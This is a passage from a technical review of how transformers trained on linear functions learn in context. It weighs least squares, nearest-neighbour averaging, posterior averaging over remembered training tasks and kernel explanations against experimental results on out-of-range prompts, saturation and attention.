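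The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of this predictor, and its implied weights were nearly identical to the predictor's at every prompt length. The predictor averages two complete regression estimates, and its prediction can lie far outside the range of the outputs in the prompt. The experiment also shows that "the model computes least squares" is too narrow a description even for linear functions, because a different distribution of $w$ in training leads to a different rule.

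### What later tests add

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how far the match with least squares extends. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) used twenty variables and forty examples, as Garg and colleagues did, but drew all training inputs from one 10-dimensional subspace. The trained model did well on new prompts from this subspace, but its error rose sharply on prompts from the ten directions orthogonal to it.

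Garg and colleagues trained their model on inputs in all directions and tested it on a subspace. Hill and colleagues instead tested directions in which no training input had varied. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces, so Hill and colleagues conclude that the model has not learned it as a general procedure.

Nearest-neighbour averaging does not explain their result any better. Rotating all the inputs into another subspace does not change the distances between them, so $k$-NN would also be equally accurate in both. A learned similarity measure could fail on the new directions, but so could a learned regression procedure, because training does not require a model to represent directions that its inputs never use. Hill and colleagues checked one simple explanation of this type, that the model runs least squares on the part of each input that lies in the training subspace. As they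 gradually moved inputs out of that subspace, the model's error differed from the error of this rule.

They also object that the model falls short of least squares on familiar prompts, where its error is several orders of magnitude higher once there are more examples than dimensions. The objection is correct, and the results of Garg and colleagues support it. It counts against the claim that the model solves least squares exactly, because an error of 0.0006 is too large for an exact solver. But averaging the nearest examples would produce a far larger error than that.

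Hill and colleagues found a way to recognise unfamiliar prompts from vectors inside the network. They collected the vectors at the input positions just before the final output and computed the main directions in which these vectors vary within each prompt. For familiar prompts, the first two directions were almost the same every time. A region fitted to contain 95% of familiar prompts contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace, but only 19% from the orthogonal subspace. For a model trained on all directions, both figures were above 90%. Before drawing conclusions about a model's algorithm from altered prompts, experimenters could use such a check to see whether the model still processes them in its usual way.

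Changes to the outputs can cause failures too. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* reports on a 12-layer transformer trained on functions of five variables with twenty examples per prompt. Its accuracy fell when the outputs came from a distribution not used in training, even though the input distribution stayed the same. Gradient descent was much less affected, because its rate of convergence depends on the inputs. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) found similar failures on nonlinear functions of ten variables when the outputs were enlarged or the range of the inputs was widened.

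These failures are not signs of averaging, because the predictions of $k$-NN and distance-based smoothers scale with the outputs, so their relative error would not change. The failures show that the trained models approximate a regression rule within a region set by their training data and follow none of the standard rules outside it.

Experiments with other architectures weaken one of the original reasons for expecting averaging, which was that attention computes weighted averages. Bhattamishra and colleagues repeated the linear regression task with several types of network. Two recurrent models, which process the prompt one item at a time, did worse than the transformer. But Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions (fixed patterns of weights applied along the sequence), matched the transformer, so a network can learn this task without any softmax average.

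Language models that were not trained on the task behave differently. In *Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning*, Lin (2026) gave the large language model Nemotron-120B noisy linear functions, with the numbers written as text. For functions of few variables, its predictions had a correlation above 0.95 with those of least squares and ridge regression. With five or more variables, every rule tested, including $k$-NN, accounted for less than 35% of the variation in its predictions. With twenty or more, Nemotron-120B and the two other language models in Lin's main comparison gave almost constant predictions.

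The high correlation for few variables is weak evidence for regression. With one variable and many examples in the prompt, 3-NN is nearly exact, so its predictions also correlate strongly with those of least squares. Lin's test with irrelevant variables is more informative, because extra coordinates distort the distances that $k$-NN relies on but hardly affect least squares. The language model handled the irrelevant variables as well as ridge regression did when only one variable mattered, but its predictions worsened even more than those of $k$-NN when two or more mattered.

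## Tests on linear functions of one variable

Averaging should do best on functions of one variable, because most queries then have close neighbours among the examples. Naim and colleagues compared averaging with transformers trained on functions of the form $f(x) = ax + b$. They trained more than 30 models, some without feed-forward networks, ranging from one layer with one attention head to the 12 layers and 8 heads that Garg and colleagues used. In the main experiments, $a$, $b$ and the inputs all came from the standard normal distribution during training.

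For the tests, they drew 100 new functions whose coefficients had a standard deviation of $\sigma$, with $\sigma$ running from 1 to 10. This is the same as multiplying ordinary training coefficients by $\sigma$. They scored every prediction made from at least two examples, because two points determine a line. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| $\sigma$ | Always zero | 3-NN | 12-layer transformer |
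|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 199 | 4.01 | 73.5 |

Least squares has no error at any $\sigma$. The transformer has lower error than 3-NN on functions like those it was trained on, and the same error at $\sigma = 3$. At $\sigma = 10$, the transformer's error is 18 times that of 3-NN.

### Why the errors grow at different rates

With one input variable, the squared error of 3-NN is $a^2\,(m - x_q)^2$, where $a$ is the slope, $m$ is the mean of the three nearest inputs and $x_q$ is the query input. The choice of neighbours depends only on the inputs, so $\sigma$ affects only the factor $a^2$, whose mean is $\sigma^2$. The reported errors follow this pattern, ranging from $0.03\sigma^2$ to $0.04\sigma^2$. The error from always predicting zero also grows as $\sigma^2$, so the 3-NN error stays at 1% to 2% of it for every $\sigma$ tested. The transformer's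 error rises from almost 0% of the zero-prediction error to 1.6% at $\sigma = 3$ and 37% at $\sigma = 10$.

Like least squares, smoothers, ridge regression and a fixed number of gradient steps weight the labels using only the inputs, so their relative error stays constant when only the outputs grow. The transformer's relative error rises, which is evidence against all these rules outside the training range, not just against least squares.

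The exact percentages are uncertain because the table seems to combine two kinds of input. The first two scored predictions use two and three examples, so 3-NN averages all of them. With standard normal inputs, these two predictions alone would add about $0.07\sigma^2$ to the score, more than the total error reported for 3-NN. The reported figures fit inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The main table in an earlier version of the paper, which has no row for 3-NN, gives nearly the same transformer errors for uniform inputs (0.32 at $\sigma = 3$ and 73.9 at $\sigma = 10$). Always predicting zero on these inputs scores 128.5 at $\sigma = 10$, so the transformer's share would be 57% instead of 37%. The ranking of the methods is the same either way.

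### Inside the training range

At $\sigma = 3$, the transformer and 3-NN have nearly equal total errors, but with these totals the mean squared difference between their predictions could be anything from about 0.001 to 1.1. The near-equal errors are therefore no evidence that the transformer averages neighbours.

The totals are more informative on ordinary prompts. The outputs contain no noise, so least squares is exact once there are two examples, and a model's squared error equals the squared difference between its prediction and that of least squares. *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions* (Naim and Asher, 2025), a follow-up later revised with Jérôme Bolte and renamed *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, gives more precise figures. A 12-layer transformer trained on inputs and coefficients between $-1$ and 1 had a mean squared error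 of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, or a typical miss of 0.003 on outputs with a standard deviation of about 0.67.

No average of the prompt's outputs can be this accurate, whatever its weights. With $n$ examples, the query lies outside the interval of the example inputs with probability $2/(n+1)$, which comes to about one in seven of the scored predictions. For these queries, the best an average can do is return the output of the outermost example. Its error over all scored predictions is then at least

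$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{39}\sum_{n=2}^{40} \frac{2}{n+1}\cdot\frac{8}{(n+2)(n+3)} \approx 0.0057$$

Here 1/3 is the mean of $a^2$, and the last fraction is the mean squared gap between the two outermost of $n+1$ inputs. The transformer's error is about 600 times smaller.

A single prompt shows the same thing. Naim and colleagues gave one of their models the function $f(x) = x$ with the example inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For the query 0.4, it predicted 0.412. When they added the pair (0.4, 0.4) and asked for the output at 0.5, it predicted 0.524. Both predictions are larger than every output in the prompt, so no average could have produced them. 3-NN would predict 0.2 and 0.3. (The paper gives 0.15 for the first query, which is the mean of all four outputs.)

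The other worked example, which uses the same function, is less decisive. The example inputs are 0.0144, $-0.4471$ and $-0.6244$, and the query is $-0.5978$. The model predicted $-0.5951$, whereas 3-NN predicts $-0.3524$. This counts against 3-NN, but the query lies between two of the example inputs, so a smoother with suitable weights could match the model's prediction.

Naim and colleagues take the conjecture about three neighbours to be about attention-only models. In the follow-up, a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no feed-forward networks had an error that rounds to 0.00 on ordinary prompts. Its error was therefore at most 0.005, slightly below that of the best possible average.

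The smallest model, a single attention layer with one head, did much worse. In a test with uniform inputs and standard normal coefficients, its error was 0.38, compared with 1.52 for always predicting zero. The error formula gives about 0.34 for the plain mean of the prompt's outputs. The model may therefore do little more than average all the outputs, although similar errors do not prove this. It could hardly find the nearest examples, because it would need an earlier layer to pair each input with its output.

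### Boundary values

To find out why the errors grow, Naim and colleagues plotted predictions for functions steeper than those in training. One model was trained on coefficients and inputs drawn uniformly between $-5$ and 5, so the largest possible output in training was $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$. On $f(x) = 9x$, its predictions followed the line between outputs of about $-30$ and 30, then levelled off at either end. These two limits are the boundary values, the smallest and largest outputs that the model produces.

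The outputs of models trained on a normal distribution still level off, even though the distribution has no largest value. On $f(x) = 10x$, the 12-layer model's outputs stopped at about $\pm 13.7$ and a six-layer model's at about $\pm 12$. Only about one training output in 2.5 million lies beyond $\pm 13.7$.

Averaging the nearest examples would not cap predictions at these values. Suppose the function is $9x$, the query is 4.6, and the nearest example inputs are 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8. Their outputs are 40.5, 42.3 and 43.2, so 3-NN, which averages them, predicts 42.0. The correct answer is 41.4, and the model predicts about 30. Averaging does better on these prompts because its predictions can be as large as the example outputs.

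Predictions levelled off at first, but those of the model trained between $-5$ and 5 became erratic on functions such as $40x + 40$. For $30x + 30$, the predictions of the 12-layer model trained on normal data did not stabilise, however many examples it received.

The follow-up uses "boundary value" in a slightly different sense, to mean the value that predictions approach as the query grows without limit. In a model trained between $-1$ and 1, with outputs of at most 2, this value was about $-0.39$ for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. Both are far from the extremes of the training outputs, so the model does not simply return the largest output from training when the query is very far out.

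Part of the explanation lies in the architecture. Before a standard transformer reads off its prediction, a step called layer normalisation shifts and rescales the final vector to a roughly fixed length. If $d$ is the number of components in that vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the step's learned scale and shift, the length of the result is at most

$$\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty \sqrt{d} + \lVert\beta\rVert$$

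A linear readout of a vector of limited length can only produce outputs up to a certain size, which depends on the model's weights and is the same for every prompt. Even a network whose earlier layers computed least squares perfectly would have this limit, so the limit isn't evidence about the rule that produces predictions below it.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that layer normalisation made their small models match gradient descent less well, but speculated that it might help with larger inputs and outputs. The later result does not directly contradict them, because they placed normalisation before the attention layers and not at the end, but it shows that normalisation can also limit a model's range.

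### Saturation as a reply

Naim and colleagues conclude that their models neither average neighbours nor perform linear regression, because a regression procedure would work for coefficients of any size. One could reply that a network with a limited number of weights only approximates a procedure, so it could come close to least squares on the values it trained on and saturate beyond them.

This reply implies a prediction that can be tested with the follow-up's data. Suppose a predictor finds the exact line but cuts its output off at $\pm 2$, the largest output possible in training between $-1$ and 1. If the test coefficients are drawn uniformly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the predictor's expected error can be calculated and compared with the errors that Naim and Asher report.

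| $\sigma$ | Always zero | Exact line, cut off at ±2 | Transformer | Transformer trained without final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 21.8 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 26 | 27 | 36 |

The cut-off line and the standard transformer have very similar errors, so saturation alone would account for most of the transformer's failure in this test. But these are total errors, and at large $\sigma$ they could not distinguish a cut-off line from a cut-off average. The model's accuracy inside the range rules out the average.

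The last column shows that the final normalisation is not the only cause. Models trained without it have no fixed ceiling, yet their errors are about the same or larger. Deleting the step from a model trained with it does not help either, since the error on ordinary prompts rises to 434. The researchers also retrained models with larger normalisation scales, which raise the ceiling, but these models did no better on large coefficients.

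A more direct test multiplies all the outputs in a prompt by a factor $\alpha$ and compares the average size of the predictions before and after:

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\text{mean size of predictions for scaled outputs}}{\alpha \times \text{mean size of predictions for original outputs}}$$

For least squares or any averaging rule with weights based on the inputs, this ratio is 1. For the transformers, with or without the final normalisation, it fell well below 1 as $\alpha$ grew. Naim and Asher infer that the model is "not merely clipping a correct internal rule". The result rules out clipping by the last step alone, but gradual saturation in earlier layers remains possible, since training never rewarded the model for producing larger numbers.

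Other results are harder to explain by saturation. If the 12-layer model trained on normal data had computed the exact line but capped its output at $\pm 13.7$, its error at $\sigma = 10$ would be about 14 with uniform inputs and about 40 with normal ones. The measured error is 73.5, so the model must also make large mistakes of another kind.

The clearest problem for the reply is a model that was trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between $-1$ and 0. Its accuracy fell sharply as soon as the inputs entered the new interval, even though they were no larger in absolute value. Shifting all the inputs by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them, so it would not affect 3-NN. It would not affect least squares with an intercept either, so neither rule describes the model on the new interval.

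### Whether attention is to blame

Softmax attention could explain such failures if large numbers made it concentrate on one position. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *SSA* that this happens. Their models multiply each input number by a fixed vector, so a large number becomes a long vector and can get a very high attention score. They tested a 12-layer model on the function $f(x) = x$ with the inputs 100, $-1.09$, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. For the last three, it predicted 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. Least squares would have predicted all three exactly.

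These wrong answers do not look like averages of three neighbours. At the input 0.78, the only earlier outputs are 100 and $-1.09$, so 3-NN predicts their mean, about 49.5. At 0.26, 3-NN predicts about 33.2. The large number disturbed the model's predictions, but the errors are much smaller than averaging would produce.

Concentrated attention also need not fall on the nearest example. Naim and Asher analysed one attention layer with no normalisation, in which each number $t$ in the prompt enters as $t$ times a fixed vector. If the query is $x$, a head's score for the number $x_j$ is $\alpha x x_j$, where the constant $\alpha$ comes from the head's weights, and its score for the query itself is $\alpha x^2$. As $x$ grows there are two main cases:

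- If $\alpha$ is positive, the query's own score outgrows all the others and the head attends only to the query.
- If $\alpha$ is negative, the head attends to the smallest number in the prompt when $x$ is large and positive, and to the largest when $x$ is large and negative.

In both cases the output approaches a straight line in $x$ whose slope depends only on the model's weights and the length of the prompt, whereas a regression rule would take the slope from the examples. The proof covers a single simplified layer, so it illustrates how a model's predictions can stop following its examples but does not describe the full 12-layer network.

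Measurements on the full model support the same conclusion. A head with attention weights $a_j$ effectively uses $1/\sum_j a_j^2$ positions. This number is $n$ when the weights on $n$ positions are equal and 1 when one position gets all the weight. Naim and Asher kept the examples in the training range of $-1$ to 1 and drew queries from $-9$ to 9. In the first layer, the average over heads fell to about 1.8 positions.

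Spreading the attention more evenly did not help. When the researchers divided a trained model's attention scores by 2, 5 or 20, its error at $\sigma = 10$ rose to 30, 32 and 37. With nearly equal attention weights everywhere, the error on ordinary prompts was 0.27, compared with $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the unaltered model. The model evidently needs selective attention to predict well, but that selectivity does not cause its failure on large coefficients.

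Naim, Bhar and colleagues propose replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly for large scores, and report that this substantially improves predictions on shifted prompts. They call softmax saturation a root cause of the failures. The follow-up weakens that claim, because all of its transformers trained from scratch with other forms of attention were highly accurate on ordinary prompts but made large errors on steeper functions.

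| Model | Error at $\sigma = 1$ | Error at $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 27 |
| Linear attention | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 |
| Sparsemax attention | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 33 |
| No attention, mean of encoded pairs | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 42 |
| Transformer features with built-in ridge regression | $7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.08 |

Linear attention uses the dot products directly as weights, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. It reached the same accuracy as softmax attention, which means success on ordinary prompts does not depend on a softmax average. Sparsemax gives many positions a weight of exactly zero.

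The network without attention encodes each example pair separately, averages these learned codes rather than the pairs' outputs, and predicts from that average and the query. Its results show that knowing a network has an averaging step tells us little about the rule it follows.

The last model in the table shows how a network with a built-in regression procedure behaves. A transformer computes features from the inputs alone, and a fixed formula then fits a ridge regression from those features to the outputs. Multiplying the outputs therefore multiplies the predictions by the same factor. At $\sigma = 10$, the model's error stays below 0.2% of the error from always predicting zero, far lower than any ordinary transformer's.

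Attention patterns in the last layer would not show which rule an ordinary model uses. A head that attends to the positions of the query's neighbours might be collecting their outputs or reading an estimate of the slope that earlier layers have stored at those positions.

### What failure outside the range shows

The range over which a model works depends on the range it was trained on. When Naim and Asher trained on inputs and coefficients between $-5$ and 5 instead of $-1$ and 1, the error at $\sigma = 10$ fell from 27 to 1.6. Training between $-10$ and 10 reduced it to 0.49, but the error at $\sigma = 1$ was 0.13. Wider training therefore extended the model's working range but reduced its precision. With a range of $-100$ to 100 and the same amount of training, errors were above 2,000 even on small coefficients.

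Larger models did not extrapolate better. In the original experiments with uniform training between $-5$ and 5, a six-layer model had an error of 15 at $\sigma = 10$, while a 12-layer model had an error of 64. Two models running the same exact algorithm would not differ in this way.

Accuracy also fell when a prompt had more examples than any in training, although additional examples cannot hurt least squares and usually help 3-NN. Naim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use the whole prompt and not a small fixed subset. That may be right, but a GPT-2-style model also has a trainable vector for each position, and training never adjusted the vectors for the later positions. This could make the predictions worse whichever rule the model followed.

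The results are compatible with those of Garg and colleagues in twenty dimensions. Their scaling test stopped at a factor of 3, where the model's error was 0.3% of the error from always predicting zero. At the same factor, the error of the 12-layer model of Naim and colleagues is about 2% of that baseline. The severe failures occur at larger factors, which Garg and colleagues did not test. In the earlier version's figures for uniform inputs, the error is 10% of the baseline at $\sigma = 5$ and 40% at $\sigma = 8$. The shape of the training distribution also matters. The follow-up's model, trained on a uniform distribution, already had an error of 15% of the baseline at $\sigma = 3$. Its training never included a coefficient above 1, whereas training on a normal distribution occasionally includes a coefficient of 3.

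The disagreement is thus partly about which sense of learning applies. The models have learned linear functions in the weaker sense, to within a few thousandths, but not in the stronger one. The evidence counts against the averaging account under either definition, because the models are too accurate inside the training range to be averaging, and outside it their predictions do not grow with the outputs as averages would.

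There may also be no single rule to find. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, experiments with deliberately altered prompts suggest that transformers with the same architecture and training recipe may learn different algorithms for the same task. Near-perfect agreement on ordinary prompts would hide such differences. Naim and colleagues propose that the model compares the prompt with similar sequences stored from training, which would tie its predictions to the range of values seen in training.

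## Averaging over remembered training tasks instead of prompt examples

A model that compares the prompt with its training data could still be averaging, but over remembered functions instead of the outputs in the prompt. Suppose training contained only three weight vectors, $(2,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. The prompt gives the output 2 for the input $(1,0)$ and the output 1 for the input $(1,1)$, and the query is $(0,1)$. The vector $(2,-1)$ fits both examples exactly, the vector $(1,0)$ misses the first output by 1, and the vector $(2,1)$ misses the second by 2. For the query, the three vectors predict $-1$, 0 and 1.

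The model could average these three predictions, giving more weight to the vectors that fit the prompt better. If the outputs have normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25, the best weights are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, and the prediction is $-0.88$. Averaging the prompt's outputs, 1 and 2, could not give a negative number.

### The remembered-task predictor

For $M$ remembered weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, all equally common in training, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the rule is

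$$\hat{w} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\, w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}(y_i - w^{(m)}\cdot x_i)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}(y_i - w^{(l)}\cdot x_i)^2\right)}$$

and the prediction is $\hat{w}\cdot x_q$. Each $p_m$ is the probability that $w^{(m)}$ produced the prompt, so $\hat{w}$ is the posterior mean. No other rule has a smaller expected squared error on prompts from the training functions. The weights are a softmax, as in an attention head, but over remembered vectors instead of positions in the prompt. As the noise goes to zero, all the weight moves to the vector that fits the prompt best.

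The table compares this rule with averages of the prompt's outputs whose weights depend only on the inputs, and with least squares.

| Property | Average of prompt outputs | Average over remembered functions | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can predict a value outside the range of the prompt's outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction triples when the query is tripled | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction triples when every output is tripled | Yes | No | Yes |
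| Equally accurate on training functions and new ones | Yes | No | Yes |

The tests that move or rescale the query therefore rule out averaging the prompt's outputs, but not averaging over remembered functions. Changing the hidden function is more informative. If both outputs in the example are tripled, the correct answer is $-3$, but the remembered-task predictor gives about 1, because $(2,1)$ is now the remembered function that fits the outputs best, though still poorly.

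### How many training functions it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested when transformers follow this rule. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ weight vectors of eight components from the standard normal distribution. Each training prompt contained up to 16 examples generated from one of these vectors, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts. The researchers varied $M$ up to about a million and compared each model's predictions with those of the remembered-task predictor, which is best for the $M$ training vectors, and ridge regression, which is best for new vectors from the same distribution.

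With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer was as accurate on those vectors as the remembered-task predictor and did poorly on new ones. With more training vectors, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression. It became much more accurate than the remembered-task predictor on new vectors but less accurate on the training vectors, even though it was trained only on those.

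To find a threshold in this gradual change, Raventós and colleagues kept the same $M$ vectors and doubled, then quadrupled, the number of prompts per training step. Up to a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ vectors (16,384 and 32,768), the additional training favoured remembering the vectors, as one would expect when the set is fixed. Above the threshold, it brought the predictions closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

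The threshold varies with model size and dimension. It was about 2,900 for a smaller model with four layers, and training that model four times as long did not change it. For a larger model, it was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. This is much slower growth than that of the number of vectors needed to cover all directions to a given precision, which grows exponentially with dimension.

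The researchers also tested weight vectors between pairs of training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 training vectors, the transformer's error followed that of the remembered-task predictor all the way from one training vector to the other. With 32,768, the transformer was as accurate as ridge regression even halfway between two training vectors, where the remembered-task predictor did badly.

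A model with imprecise memories might do better than one with exact memories, because each remembered vector would also cover nearby vectors. Raventós and colleagues therefore replaced each remembered vector with a normal distribution centred on it and chose the width that worked best on new functions. With $2^{13}$ or more training vectors, the transformer was still more accurate than the model with imprecise memories.

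### Models that generalise and then forget

With an intermediate number of training vectors, the answer also depends on when training stops. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and tracked the errors during training. With $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ vectors, the error on new functions first fell to the level of ridge regression, then rose again and ended between the errors of the two rules. With $2^{12}$ or more vectors, the final models agreed with ridge regression. This number is lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues because it measures agreement at the end of training, while the threshold measures the effect of training longer.

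*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same return to memory in linear regression and two other tasks. It models a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two rules' predictions, using a formula with three adjustable numbers to set the weights from how well each rule fits the training data and how complex it is. This weighted average predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, but that does not show that the network contains two separate procedures.

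*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides some evidence from inside a network, though for a task other than regression. It studies sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. Simple linear decoders applied to the network's internal summary of a prompt suggest that the summary encodes how probable each chain is, not the transition statistics themselves. An average over remembered tasks would need these probabilities.

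### Could memory explain the results in twenty dimensions?

With the 32 million weight vectors that Garg and colleagues used in training, a model might conceivably find a close match for any test function. They calculated how much this could help. If a model uses the vector $w$ when the true one is $w_*$, its expected normalised squared error on standard normal queries is

$$\frac{\lVert w - w_* \rVert^2}{d}$$

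*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* tests whether a model could succeed by recalling the closest weight vector from training. When the closest of 32 million random vectors was chosen for each of 500 new vectors, the average error over 20 repetitions was 0.216. With only 10,000 vectors to choose from, it was 0.505. The trained model's error with forty examples was below 0.001. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did almost as well, so it can't have been choosing the best one from memory.

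Remembering whole prompts is even less plausible, because the forty inputs of a prompt alone contain 800 numbers. Still, a model trained on one million distinct prompts was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted model.

This check assumes that the model uses a single remembered vector, but an average of several can be closer to the true vector than any one of them. When training has no noise, the remembered-task predictor selects only the best-fitting vector, so it does not benefit from averaging. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) compares transformers with this noiseless predictor on functions that lie between training functions. The transformers do about as well as the predictor when there are few training functions and better when there are many.

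The test with tripled weight vectors rules out other averages too. In any given direction, the largest component among 32 million random vectors is about 5.5, and no weighted average of them can exceed that. A tripled weight vector typically has a length of about 13. Any average of the remembered vectors, with weights chosen from the examples, would therefore have a normalised error of at least about 3, whereas the model's error on these prompts was 0.0278.

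Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 10,000 for both 16 and 32 dimensions, so the success with 10,000 vectors may not last with longer training. This is only a guess, because they trained with noisy outputs, while Garg and colleagues trained without noise.

### Stored projections

Naim and colleagues suggest a looser kind of memory for their models of one-variable functions, in which the attention layers store "projections", mappings from training inputs to their outputs. For the first input in a prompt, the model would find a similar stored input and predict something close to its output. This prediction is usually wrong, because different functions can give different outputs for similar inputs. Once the prompt contains the first correct output, the model would keep only the mappings consistent with it. If several remain, the model could interpolate between them, and each further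 example narrows the choice.

Stored sequences closer to the prompt would influence the prediction more. Beyond the boundary values, the closest stored item would be the boundary value itself, which would explain why predictions level off there. Naim and colleagues also conjecture that more layers and heads help because they let the model store more sequences. They do not think that the models simply memorise, partly because a model trained on coefficients between $-1$ and $1$ did better on larger coefficients than they would expect from memory alone.

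Garg and colleagues' check is weak evidence against this proposal, because a function $ax + b$ has only two coefficients. Among about 80,000 random functions with coefficients between $-1$ and 1, the closest one would match any new function in that range with a mean squared error of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, the same error as the 12-layer transformer in the follow-up study. Training used hundreds of times as many functions, so high accuracy is compatible with both memory and regression.

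Naim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown transformers work this way, and they plan to examine what individual layers compute. To make exact predictions, the proposal also needs a definition of distance between sequences and a rule for combining them. If the stored items are whole linear functions, the proposal becomes the remembered-task predictor, which does not explain why the models' predictions level off for distant queries, since an average of straight lines is also a straight line. Storing pairs of numbers from the training range would avoid this problem.

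One test would be to train a model on millions of functions, none with a slope between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that relied on the closest stored functions would treat a true slope of 0.45 as about 0.4 and a true slope of 0.55 as about 0.6. If it used a regression rule instead, its estimated slope would rise evenly across the gap. A more direct test would be to locate a stored mapping inside the network, alter it, and check whether predictions change only for prompts that resemble that mapping.

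### Regression from comparisons between whole prompts

Comparing a prompt with stored prompts can itself produce something close to regression. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show this with kernel regression, a method that learns no internal features. They write each prompt as one long list of numbers:

$$z = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_q)$$

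With seven examples in five dimensions, the list has 47 numbers. The method keeps every training prompt $z^{(m)}$ and predicts

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m} c_m\, K(z, z^{(m)})$$

where $K$ measures the similarity between two prompts and the coefficients $c_m$ come from fitting the correct answers to all the training prompts. These coefficients can be negative, so the prediction is not an average of stored answers.

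In their theory, similarity depends only on the lengths of the two lists and their dot product,

$$z \cdot z' = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i \cdot x_i' + y_i\, y_i'\right) + x_q \cdot x_q'$$

Two prompts are similar if their numbers match position by position, whether or not they come from similar functions. Two prompts with the same weight vector but independent inputs have an average dot product of zero, just like two prompts with unrelated weight vectors.

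Such a crude comparison can still work because $K$ also contains higher powers of the dot product. The cube $(z\cdot z')^3$ multiplies out into products of three numbers from one prompt times the same three from the other. Summed over all the stored prompts, it becomes a fixed formula with one coefficient for each product of three numbers in the new prompt. Products of an output, a coordinate of its input and a coordinate of the query are enough to build

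$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

for standard normal inputs and training vectors with mean zero. This is the averaging estimator with its scale adjusted, or one gradient step of the best size. It recovers on average a share $n/(n+d+1)$ of the weight vector, which is only 54% with seven examples in five dimensions.

For most of their kernel experiments, Turnbull and Simon used a measure designed to need fewer training prompts. It multiplies the dot product of two prompts' queries by a score that compares their example lists. The score is large when the lists nearly match, or when one list nearly matches the other with all signs reversed, which leaves the linear function unchanged.

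As the number of training prompts grows, the method goes through three phases. At first, it uses the mean of the training weight vectors for every prompt. Then it learns the formula above and does fairly well on new functions. Finally, it learns products of more numbers and approaches the remembered-task predictor. In an experiment with eight training functions and a network that approximates the kernel method, the error on new functions fell as the number of prompts grew from about $10^5$ to $10^6$, then rose again after about $10^7$.

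This account explains forgetting without assuming two competing procedures. The simplest part of the remembered-task predictor is close to regression and depends only on the mean and spread of the training vectors. The more complicated parts depend on finer details of the vectors' distribution, which would vanish if it were exactly normal. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the training set's closeness to a normal distribution matters, rather than the number of vectors it contains. Their network, trained on just four vectors in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal spread in all directions, predicted new functions almost perfectly from 96 examples and had not begun to memorise after nearly a billion prompts.

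They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, each trained on a set of 256 weight vectors in eight dimensions. The sets all had mean zero and equal spread but differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on ordinary random vectors began to memorise earliest, and those trained on vectors with the kurtosis reduced to 30% began later. Those trained on vectors with no excess kurtosis over a normal distribution still predicted new functions well at the end of training. Training covered about 19 million prompts, far fewer than Raventós and colleagues used, so these transformers might still begin to memorise if trained for longer.

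## How softmax layers can compute a regression

Every softmax head outputs a weighted average, yet transformers trained on linear functions make predictions that no average of the prompt's outputs could match. Two features of the architecture make this possible. First, a transformer multiplies each head's output by learned numbers before adding it to the rest. These numbers can be negative, so a layer can subtract one average from another. Second, from the second layer on, heads can average quantities computed by earlier layers instead of the outputs $y_i$.

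### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose a head scores each example by $\beta\, x_i \cdot x_q$, with $\beta$ so small that the attention is nearly flat. For small $t$, $e^t$ is approximately $1 + t$, so the softmax weights are

$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\bigl(1 + \beta\,(x_i - \bar{x})\cdot x_q\bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the example inputs. With $\bar{y}$ for the mean output, the head returns

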